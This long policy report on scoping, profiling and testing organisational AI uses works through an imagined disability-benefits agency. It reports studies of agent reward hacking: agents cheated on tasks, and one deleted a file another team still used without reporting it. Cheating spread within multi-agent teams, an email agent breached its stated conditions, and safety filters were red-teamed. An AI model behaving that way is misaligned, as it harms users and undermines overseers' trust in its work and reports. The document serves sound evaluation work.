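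Four controls together eliminated the breaches: a purpose statement repeated at every turn, a limit on what the agent could search for, a log, and a check before each email. Voroshilov says each control that acts on the agent is sufficient on its own, but the study never tested the search limit alone, and stating the purpose only at the start had left four breaches. Any platform could offer these controls, but they don't work without the list of conditions, which only the firm could supply.

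### People using a chatbot for medical advice

Neither of these experiments included a human user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. Doctors had prepared ten, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any source and usually chose a search engine or the health service's website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

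The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | significantly better than people using the models |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference |

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. Of the conversations that contained a relevant condition, at most about half can have led to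 a final answer that included one.

The models' own advice also varied with the wording. Two people sent similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical-exam questions about the same conditions. Models sometimes scored above 80% where people using the same model scored below 20%. The researchers also had a second AI model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the participants' scores. This is a problem for anyone hoping to assess thousands of uses cheaply with simulated users, until someone shows that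 newer simulations do better.

The gap of 60 percentage points may overstate the damage. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 on average. The gap in choosing an action, which doesn't have this problem, was about 12 points. The data date from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also not ill, and they had no professional training, unlike an officer who reads medical evidence every day. The percentages therefore can't be applied to the benefits agency, but the finding that people can fail to get information from a model that has it is a good reason to test officers and summaries together.

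### Filters outside their usual subjects

A platform's filters can also become ineffective when the subject changes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested several open-source filters. They used the investment industry's laws and rules to list the risks that matter to its firms, then collected test cases by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The filters missed most of the risks on the list.

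Some of this was predictable, since the makers of general filters mainly had dangers such as toxic language and violence in mind. But even when a general safety standard covers a topic, its rule may not fit the use. A general-purpose safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons allows financial advice as long as it comes with a disclaimer. An investment adviser in the US may have a legal duty to serve the client's best interest, and a disclaimer doesn't satisfy that duty. A filter could apply the benchmark's rule perfectly and still let through advice that the firm can't lawfully give.

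A separate dataset, *Poly-Guard* (2025), gives similar results. It scores filters on requests that break written policies, using F1, which is 1 for a filter that catches every violation without false alarms and 0 for one that catches none. On one set of financial rules, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety averaged 0.000 and Meta's Llama Guard 2 averaged 0.658. A small version of the later Llama Guard 3 scored 0.456. Even the best of these filters was poor, but the choice between them would still have mattered to an investment firm. Both studies are from 2025 and tested filters by themselves, so a current platform with several layers of protection might do better.

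### How much models differ on the same tasks

The strongest evidence that the choice of platform matters comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Twenty models ran the same 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

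The scenarios resemble office problems. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't file a report. Even with excellent instructions for that job, an organisation could be much safer with one model than with another.

The differences at the top of the table are less certain. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic had cheating rates between 0.8% and 4.1%, and the uncertainty range for one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can't confidently rank those six but can avoid a model that cheats more than half the time. Buyers also can't rely on brand alone, because Google's newer Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

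Like any platform-wide average, these scores can hide differences between scenarios. With 25 scenarios, a rate of 4% could mean that a model cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others. The best model also depends on the danger. The newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to instructions hidden in documents. The benefits agency, which receives thousands of letters from outside, might care more about that result than about cheating.

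Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its rates can't be compared directly with those from other testers, who define and detect cheating differently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts actions that go outside a test's scope or break an explicit rule. It uses an automated monitor to find them and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

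*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell by about three quarters overall, but instructions meant to prevent it increased it in four models, and some of the remaining cheating took forms that were harder to foresee. As with the verification scaffold, an instruction that worked on most models still needed to be tested on each new one.

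A low rate of cheating by a single agent may not carry over to a team of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among those with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Moving from one assistant per employee to teams of agents is therefore a change of use that could invalidate an organisation's earlier test results, even if the model stays the same.

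### How much does each level contribute?

The scaffold experiment allows a rough calculation. Each average in its table can be split into four parts:

average = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + remainder

The model effect is how far a model's average across all four scaffolds is above or below the overall mean, and the scaffold effect is the same measure for a scaffold across all three models. The remainder is specific to the pairing of model and scaffold. Squaring and summing the effects attributes about 18% of the variation between the averages to the model, 19% to the scaffold and 63% to the pairing. Some of that 63% is chance, since each average comes from 12 transcripts, and one result, Claude's 2.00, strongly influences it. Even so, predictions based only on how well each model and each scaffold did in general would have been poor.

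The shares would differ for other models and uses. In the medical study, the models scored between 90.8% and 99.2% at naming a relevant condition when tested alone, a difference of about 8 points, while adding a human user lowered the score by about 60 points. Choosing a better model from those three would therefore have done little for the public. In Gray Swan's tests, the models differ by as much as 62 points, but the best six differ by only about 3. An organisation that has already ruled out the worst models therefore has less to gain from switching again, and probably more from working on its own instructions, data and staff.

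This evidence supports choosing a platform carefully and then testing it in each important use. It doesn't show that deployment always matters more than the model, because no study here tested a representative range of models in a representative range of real uses. Most of the experiments also examined only the system's output, and none followed a real organisation's decision through to the person it affected. In the made-up calculation for the benefits agency, 2% of summaries omitted an important fact and officers noticed half of the gaps. A better model might reduce the omissions, and a better procedure might help officers notice more of them, but none of these experiments measured either rate.

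## How should a use case be scoped?

Before an organisation can test a use of AI, it has to decide what the use includes, which is called scoping. The scope largely determines what an assessment can find. If the benefits agency assesses "the staff assistant" as a single use case, most of its test sample will be memos and emails, and the average result could hide a serious problem with disability claims. The testers also couldn't set one pass mark that made sense for both routine correspondence and disability claims.

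An agency could not assess every prompt separately. If 20,000 staff each write ten prompts a day and each prompt takes ten minutes to review, the agency would need about 33,000 hours of review a day, the work of more than 4,000 full-time reviewers.

A scope can also end too early. Suppose the agency defines the use as "summarising long documents" and finds that 98% of summaries include every important fact. With 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 claimants would have a summary that leaves out an important fact, and the assessment would stop before anyone asked what happened to them.

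### What the definitions leave open

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of US federal agencies, requires most of them to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) uses the same definition. Neither document explains how specific a scenario has to be.

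GAO also defines a use case as a "specific scenario", but its main example is Maven, a defence project that began in 2017 and identifies objects in imagery and video. Different military commands could use Maven's results for very different decisions. The use cases GAO examined included "agentic AI", which is a type of technology. With boundaries this loose, the Pentagon's total of 378 use cases means little. A department that counted each command's use of Maven separately would report a higher number without using AI any differently.

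Researchers at IBM have proposed more precise terms, but they give "use case" a different meaning. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) apply it to a whole domain, such as hiring and promotion. They call a specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews, a "use". The "context" is the surrounding circumstances, including who works with the model and where its output goes. OMB's "use case" is therefore roughly IBM's "use" and "context" together. In IBM's terms, the disability summaries are a use within the use case of public benefits.

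The domain helps identify which laws apply. New York City, for instance, requires a bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. But a domain is too broad to test. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely produces false summaries. Its error rate may be acceptable for someone who wants the gist of a film review but a serious risk for someone who relies on a summary of a legal contract.

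A practical rule is to combine activities in one scope only if the same evidence would apply to all of them. In its April 2025 memo on federal AI use, OMB similarly tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with substantially similar risks. Summaries for new disability claims and for renewals could probably share a scope if the files, the officers and the consequences of an error are much the same, but summaries of complaints about the agency's offices would need a separate one.

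### A procedure in ten steps

The IBM paper includes a questionnaire for people who propose a use, and OMB specifies what agencies must document for their most consequential uses. Together they provide most of a workable procedure:

1. State the purpose as a problem to solve, and say what would count as an improvement on the current process. "Summarise documents" is only a task. In the EU, the purpose a provider states also has legal effects.
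2. List the users, including people who receive the output second-hand and never open the assistant.
3. List the people affected, and note whose cases are likely to be hardest for the system.
4. Follow the output until someone acts on it. Record what that person decides and what else they consult.
5. List the data that goes in and who wrote it. IBM's questionnaire asks whether malicious outsiders could use the model. An agency with an internal tool would answer no, yet an outsider could still plant instructions in a letter.
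6. Record the tools the system can operate, its permissions, its fixed instructions and the model version.
7. Work out how staff would do the job without AI. This provides a fallback during an outage and a baseline for tests.
8. Exclude the nearby uses that staff will be tempted to try.
9. Predict how the use might drift from its purpose, and choose a measurement that would reveal the change.
10. Name an owner who answers for the resulting decisions and can stop the use. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the outcome of the work, which at the benefits agency would rule out the IT department.

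For the medical summaries, the result might look like this:

| Item | Scope statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help officers find the relevant evidence in long medical files faster, without increasing wrongful refusals |
| Users | Trained officers who decide new disability claims and renewals |
| People affected | Claimants, especially those with long or disorderly files, several conditions, or letters in another language |
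| Decision served | Whether to award or refuse the benefit; the officer decides from the full file |
| Data | The complete medical file for one claim, including letters from outside the agency |
| Tools and permissions | Read-only access to the open case; no web search, no changes to records, no messages; tested model and instructions only |
| Fallback | Officers read the file without a summary, and managers adjust their targets |
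| Excluded uses | Recommending a decision, judging honesty, ranking claims, detecting fraud, deciding appeals, summarising incomplete files |
| Foreseeable drift | Officers stop opening the file; check how often they open it before a refusal, and for how long |
| Owner | Head of disability decisions, who can suspend the summaries |

The agency can now test specific claims, such as whether officers given a summary wrongly refuse more people than officers who read the file unaided. Software can enforce some lines of the statement, for instance by comparing page counts and declining to summarise forty pages of a sixty-page file. Written limits are weaker. Voroshilov's simulated email agent broke conditions stated in its instructions.

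An inventory entry is not a substitute for this statement, because the form for OMB's 2025 inventory has no separate field for the users, the decision the use case supports or the excluded uses. The form does cover the problem, the expected benefits, the outputs, the supplier and whether the use involves personal information.

### Everyday tools and summaries that feed decisions

Few organisations could complete all ten steps for everything their staff do with a chatbot. OMB's 2025 guidance lets federal agencies report twenty everyday uses collectively, on the grounds that reporting on every commercial AI product individually would be impracticable. The list includes writing first drafts, summarising a long report, generating code, sorting incoming email and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency certifies that it has these uses and can report each one once, however many offices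 share it. The 2024 guidance had no category for everyday tools. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory, so the guidance does not require individual entries for uses of GenAI.mil.

An agency must still report every high-impact use individually. OMB considers AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services.

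This division can be hard to apply, as the disability summaries show. A sixty-page medical file is a lengthy report in the ordinary sense, so an agency could include the summaries in its collective entry. But OMB presumes that a use is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for deciding who gets benefits. The same software could therefore fall into either category, depending on what the officer does with the summary.

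Federal hiring raises the same problem. In the government personnel office's advice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) tells agencies to "identify what in fact supplies the justification for the decision". In his view, a summary of a job application is generally not a principal basis if it refers back to the original documents and the official reviews them before deciding. If officials approve the AI's output without independently reviewing the record, the use is high-impact, even if the procedure formally includes a review. Kupor's advice covers only hiring and is not an official ruling by OMB, but the reasoning also makes sense for benefits.

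Suppose the agency's officers open the full file for 90% of their 100,000 claims. The other 10,000 claimants receive decisions based on the summary. The agency can't know in advance which claimants those will be, so it should treat the whole use as high-impact.

Summaries may save very little time if officers have to review the whole file, so an agency that relies on large savings is probably relying on some officers not to read everything. Page references help only partly, because they let an officer check what a summary includes but can't lead anyone to a specialist's note that the summary omits.

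Some critics consider the principal-basis test too narrow. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that summaries and recommendations can strongly influence a hiring decision and still escape the required safeguards. Other employment and privacy rules still apply, as Kupor notes in the memo, but Anex-Ries is right that a tool can influence a decision without being its main justification. An agency can allow for this by reporting the disability summaries individually from the start. OMB tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion when they are unsure whether to report a use, and an extra entry does far less harm than leaving a system that affects 100,000 people unexamined.

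Officials can disagree about whether a use case is high-impact even when the software singles out individual cases. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed. Whether the pilot was high-impact depends largely on what happens to a borrower after a loan is flagged. Officials would have had to specify this in a scope statement, though that might not have settled the disagreement.

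### When a use needs a new scope

A scope statement can become out of date even if the software stays the same. OMB defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition explicitly includes significant changes of context, scope or intended purpose. This test is useful because it ties the need for a new assessment to the organisation's existing evidence.

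A change of users can fail that test. If the agency gives its summaries to appeals staff, its earlier trials with claims officers are little evidence of how appeals staff will use them. An appeal is also supposed to correct mistakes in the original decision, but a reviewer who starts from the same summary may overlook the same missing note.

New data can have a similar effect. An agency that tested the assistant on typed hospital letters would need new evidence before including handwritten notes. A new tool permission may change the consequences of an error even if the error rate stays the same. If the assistant can write to the case record, a mistaken diagnosis could remain there and influence decisions for years.

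Model updates need a more flexible rule because providers release them too often for an agency to realistically do a full reassessment each time. If only the version number in the scope statement has changed, the agency can keep the scope and repeat its most important tests. It needs a new scope if the update changes what the system can do, such as by adding web search, or if the repeated tests show that the old results no longer hold.

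The hardest change to notice occurs when staff begin to follow advice as if it were a decision. Nobody has to approve this change, and the system's settings may remain exactly as they were. Routine management figures can still expose it. If a careful reading of a sixty-page file takes an hour, and managers expect an officer to decide twelve claims in an eight-hour day, the officer has

8 × 60 / 12 = 40 minutes

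for each claim. Officers with typical files therefore can't meet the target and read everything, whatever the procedure requires. The agency should then lower the target or rewrite the scope to admit that some decisions rest on the summary. Kupor similarly recommends that agencies revisit their classification of a use if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented.

Purpose can also change when one team finds a new use for another team's output. Suppose analysts combine thousands of medical summaries to see which conditions are becoming more common. No decision about an individual depends on their work. A year later, investigators search the same collection for claimants whose symptoms look suspicious. Kupor considers a comparable case in hiring, where an agency later uses aggregate statistics to make a decision about an identifiable person, and concludes that this is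 a distinct use and needs its own assessment. The investigators would need a new scope even though they hadn't changed the summaries or the software that produced them.

### Workflows with several agents

An organisation may also divide a job among several AI agents. At the benefits agency, one agent might sort the documents in a file, another extract the medical findings and a third write the summary. If the agency scopes each agent separately, none appears to affect a claimant much. The first only sorts documents, and the second only copies information from them.

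Separate scopes can also hide how errors accumulate. Suppose the agency accepts an agent if it loses no more than 2% of the important facts it receives. Each of the three agents loses 1%, so they all pass. If the losses are independent, the share of facts that reaches the officer is

0.99³ ≈ 0.97

The workflow loses about 3%, which is more than the agency would accept from any one agent. The agency therefore needs to scope the whole chain as one use case, from the incoming documents to the officer's decision, and test the final result.

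Each agent still needs its own entry under tools and permissions. The sorting agent, for example, does not need to edit case records. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends authorising and monitoring each deployed agent, partly because many agents may share one model and a flaw in it could affect them all at once. A shared model also makes the independence assumption less realistic. If all three agents tend to overlook the same kinds of fact, the total loss could be below 3%, but a later agent would also be less likely to notice what an earlier one had missed.

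*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is guidance for state and local governments. It covers people who assemble existing agents and tools into a new workflow for non-experts, but not an organisation that buys a general chatbot for all its staff. That limit is reasonable for a builders' guide, but an agency shouldn't use it to decide what to scope. An officer can carry out all three steps in an ordinary chat window without anyone building a workflow, and the claimant faces the same risk.

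## How should a use case be profiled and tested?

Once an organisation has scoped a use, it has to decide how much testing the use needs. To do so, it profiles the use by describing the features that determine its risk, mainly how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to catch it in time. At the benefits agency, profiling might justify only a short form for memo drafting, but it would justify a full trial for the disability summaries.

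A profile can also lead an organisation to drop a use case. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), too many US state leaders plan how to implement AI before deciding whether AI is appropriate. The agency might find, for example, that a better index to each medical file would save officers nearly as much time as AI would, with less risk.

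### Features that set the level of scrutiny

Seven features cover most of what an assessor needs to know:

| Feature | Question | Disability summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What could an error cost someone? | The income that a sick or disabled person lives on |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the harm? | The agency can repay the money, but it can't undo an eviction |
| People affected | How many are there, and how well could they cope with an error? | 100,000 claims a year, many from people too ill to argue |
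| Weight in the decision | How much depends on the output? | Little if the officer reads the file, almost everything otherwise |
| Autonomy | What can the system do without approval? | Almost nothing, since it has read-only access |
| Ease of checking | How would a user notice an error? | Page references expose invented facts, but an omission leaves no trace |
| Route of appeal | Can the person affected find and contest the error? | Claimants can appeal, but don't know what the summary left out |

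The features interact. In the earlier made-up calculation, the agency wrongly refused 250 people a year because a summary omitted a fact and the officer didn't notice. If officers noticed 95% of the gaps instead of half, the number would fall to 25. If instead a fifth of the 250 appealed and won, 200 would still have a lasting loss. Checking and appeals each multiply the number of people harmed by some fraction, which adding up points can't represent well. Neither makes the harm less severe for the people still affected, so a profile should record severity separately.

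### Points, lists and triage questions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory, points-based questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so it would probably cover the disability summaries. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final result.

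The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for up to 55 points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels have stricter requirements in areas such as peer review and human involvement.

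The typical error of a points score is to let low scores in some areas cancel a high score in another. Suppose a project earned every available point for impact and for the type of decision, but none elsewhere. Its score would be

(52 + 8) / 169 ≈ 36%

which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows how much the result depends on questions about data and design. Thresholds cause another problem. A project with 95 risk points scores 56% and belongs in Level III. If it also has 62 safeguard points, the deduction brings it down to 48% and Level II, but with 61 it gets no deduction at all.

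The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a team that has investigated less can end up with a lower risk score.

A list of named uses is quicker and more predictable. The EU's AI Act designates most high-risk systems this way. A list is typically wrong about uses that nobody had in mind when drafting it. It can miss a dangerous new use, or include a trivial one because it belongs to a listed field. The wording can also be so broad that a serious use counts as an everyday one, as could happen with the disability summaries under OMB's category for everyday uses.

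Triage relies on direct questions about the features that matter. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) developed the *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026) with the Inter-American Development Bank for health ministries and hospitals. It begins with seven multiple-choice questions that take about five minutes. The answers help to place a use in one of three tiers, but some features put it in the top tier whatever its average score, including a direct influence on eligibility, automation of human decisions and effects on vulnerable people. Assessors who are unsure must choose the higher tier, and they may not manually downgrade a use.

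Triage questions tend to go wrong when assessors interpret them differently. One assessor could say the disability summaries support a decision without determining it, which scores 2, while another could say they directly influence eligibility, which scores 4. PAHO tells assessors to choose the more serious answer if both apply, but its examples of bottom-tier uses include summarising documents with a language model. The triggers can also be too broad, since nearly everything a disability agency does affects vulnerable people, including sending a text message about its opening hours.

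Point scores can mislead here too. In the opening questions, an undefined objective, a weak case for using AI and a plan to build the system in-house each score 4. The scoring table labels their average of 4.0 "high" strategic value, although the accompanying guidance treats vague objectives as a sign of limited value.

The best combination is probably to let a few severe features set a minimum level of scrutiny, and to use points only to raise it. A list can then settle the cases that obviously need the most or the least scrutiny. The disability summaries would need a full test because a wrongful refusal would do serious harm and an omission is hard to notice, and the system's lack of autonomy would not offset those features.

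### From a profile to a decision

PAHO's checklist for top-tier uses covers governance, human control, bias and readiness for deployment. Each "yes" earns two points and each "partial" one. To proceed, a use must score at least 70 out of 100 on each of public health value, institutional readiness and protection against bias. Five requirements apply regardless of the scores: tests on different groups of people, external validation, a working human override, a senior owner and a monitoring plan. If any is missing, the organisation must reconsider or redesign the use. PAHO's worked example, a national system for detecting disease outbreaks, scores 76 for public health value but 30.6 for readiness and 25 for protection against bias. Even with passing scores, the organisation would have to reconsider or redesign it, because nobody had tested it on different groups or validated it independently.

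Other instruments leave the scoring to the organisation. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, does not specify how much risk is acceptable. In its Map function, which comes before measurement, an organisation describes the system's intended purpose and setting, classifies its task, compares expected benefits and costs with a suitable baseline, examines components from other suppliers, and estimates how likely and how large each effect on people would be. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to continue.

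NIST uses "profile" to mean an application of the framework to a particular setting. A current profile describes what an organisation does now, and a target profile describes what it wants to achieve. For the disability summaries, the current profile might record that nobody measures how often facts are omitted, while the target profile might set a maximum omission rate and name the person who checks it. NIST's Generative AI Profile of 2024 covers risks that many sectors share, so it can help an agency draw up a profile for its own use case but can't replace that profile.

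ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers when to assess, who should approve the result and how to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. The assessment describes the system, its data and model, the setting, the people affected, and the foreseeable benefits, harms, failures and misuse. The standard has no common points score, which suits organisations with unusual work but makes their results hard to compare, because two agencies could follow it carefully and still put the same use at different levels.

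### What Singapore's pilot found

A profile identifies the harms to worry about, and testing has to establish how often they occur. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot examined how organisations do this in practice. In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and communications regulator, matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just its underlying model.

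Testers chose measures to fit the harms. For a tool that screened job candidates, they compared results by sex and race. For an airport chatbot, they counted how often it refused questions it should have answered. They ran simulation tests, such as unusual scenarios, on ten of the applications. They tested nine with data specific to the use, seven with deliberate attacks and only five with standard benchmarks. One firm introduced missing values and numerical errors into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant to see how they affected its answers.

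The closest match to the benefits agency was Changi General Hospital, which used AI to summarise medical reports. Its main concern was that the tool might extract facts wrongly or recommend the wrong follow-up monitoring for a patient. The testers used the hospital's historical data, but most participants had little such data and had to create realistic substitutes.

The pilot gives useful evidence about the work of testing, but not about how well the 17 applications worked, because the organisers did not seek access to the test results. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants found it easy to run tests and compute numbers, but hard to choose the right tests and interpret the results. It also concludes that human experts were critical at every stage. The Foundation and its parent body have continued the work since July 2025 through the *Global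 AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which still matches deployers with testers.

### What NIST's ARIA pilot found

NIST's ARIA programme compared three ways of testing the same application. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions or give travel advice. Testers first gave each application fixed prompts, then had people try to make it fail, and finally had people use it as they normally might.

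NIST (2025) combined annotators' judgements with testers' questionnaire answers to produce scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Deliberate attacks | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

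NIST warns against comparing the three applications because they did different tasks. But each application's risk score varied widely with the method of testing. Fixed prompts produced the lowest score for the travel and television applications and the highest for the meal planner. Each fixed test had only three to eight prompts, so the exact gaps between scores don't mean much. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results, so a good result on one test can't hide a bad one on another.

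People who used the travel and meal applications in the normal way also gave them better scores than the annotators did. An agency should therefore be wary of treating staff satisfaction as evidence that a tool is accurate, especially when the likely error is an omission that staff can't see.

Annotators also had difficulty deciding whether an application had released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. In an uncalibrated set of judgements, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. People can't always agree on what counts as a television spoiler, so an agency needs to define "important medical fact" carefully. ARIA's scores are unsuitable as a pass mark because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not for oversight or certification.

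### A pass mark for omitted facts

The benefits agency could begin with a random sample of 1,000 closed claims. Before seeing any summaries, two experienced officers would read each file and mark every fact that could change the award. A doctor would settle any disagreements. A summary would fail if it omitted any of those facts. The testers shouldn't use the original decision as the correct answer, because the officer who made it may have missed something.

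The pass mark should come from the process without AI, since officers who read sixty pages also miss things. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose unaided officers overlook an important fact in 0.6% of claims, and that officers with summaries fail to notice half of the omissions. If q is the share of summaries with an omission, the new process is no worse than the old one when

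q × 0.5 ≤ 0.006, or equivalently q ≤ 0.012

The summaries therefore need an omission rate of 1.2% or less, so the 2% in the earlier calculation would fail. If a quarter of missed facts lead to a wrongful refusal, unaided officers would wrongly refuse 150 people a year as a result, compared with 250 for officers using the summaries. The calculation assumes that officers never overlook a fact in the summary, so the real limit should be somewhat stricter.

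The pass mark is no more than six failures in 1,000. If six of the 1,000 summaries omit an important fact, the agency can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 1.2%, but with seven the upper limit rises to about 1.3%. A sample with an omission rate just under 1.2% would not be enough, because the agency could have been lucky with its choice of files. The test is demanding, since a system with a true omission rate of 0.5% would still fail about a quarter of the time. A larger sample would make that less likely.

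The agency also has to test the officers, because the pass mark depends on how many omissions they notice. It can take 200 closed files, remove one important fact from each summary and count how often officers notice. If they miss half, the result will be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The officers should work to their normal daily target, since people with unlimited time will probably check more carefully. Comparing the final decisions of officers with and without summaries would require far more claims, because wrongful refusals of this kind are rare. The agency would need about 31,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from 0.15% to 0.25%.

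The sample also has to cover different kinds of claimant. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that bias in a model can grow when an organisation builds the model into its decisions. For example, speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and its errors could enter a court's official record. They argue that deployers are better placed than providers to find such problems because deployers know the setting.

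If a tenth of the agency's claimants have letters in another language, the random sample will contain about 100 of their files. Even with no failures among them, the true omission rate for the group could be as high as 3%. The agency would need at least 250 such files, with no failures, to show that the group meets the 1.2% limit. It should therefore collect extra files from groups likely to have high failure rates, and report their results separately.

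Testing must continue after launch because files, staff habits and models all change. Each month, a second officer can read the full files for 50 randomly chosen claims, without the summaries, before the decisions take effect. This is a better way to detect problems than relying on appeals, since claimants can't complain about an omission they don't know about. PAHO also requires top-tier systems to have written conditions for suspension, such as performance below a set level or the loss of human override, and a plan for returning to manual work.

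### Cost, box-ticking and bias

The most common complaint about such testing is that it takes too much work. If each medical file takes an hour to read, two readers would need a total of 2,000 hours to prepare the agency's 1,000-file test. That is equal to 2% of the 100,000 hours a year that unaided officers would spend reading the same kind of file. The complaint is much stronger for a small town that handles 300 claims a year and doesn't have 1,000 files. Several towns could share a test if their files and procedures were similar enough, but otherwise a small organisation may do better to keep reading the files unaided.

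Low-risk uses need far less profiling and testing. PAHO estimates that its checklist takes five to seven minutes for the lowest-risk tier and 25 to 35 minutes for the highest. Those times don't include gathering the evidence, which takes most of the effort.

Short forms also encourage box-ticking. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, warns that completing a process isn't the same as understanding an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework, a draft from August 2026, as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations.

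Scores can make box-ticking worse by making weak answers look precise. In AI-GUARD's worked example, a chatbot for policy drafting scores 20 out of 26 points, or 77%, and receives conditional approval. However, the formula misprints the maximum as 36, which would give 56% and a recommendation to redesign the use. A better defence is to state a measurable claim and its pass mark before testing begins. A claim such as "no more than six failures in 1,000" is much harder to satisfy with paperwork than a checklist item such as "monitoring plan defined".

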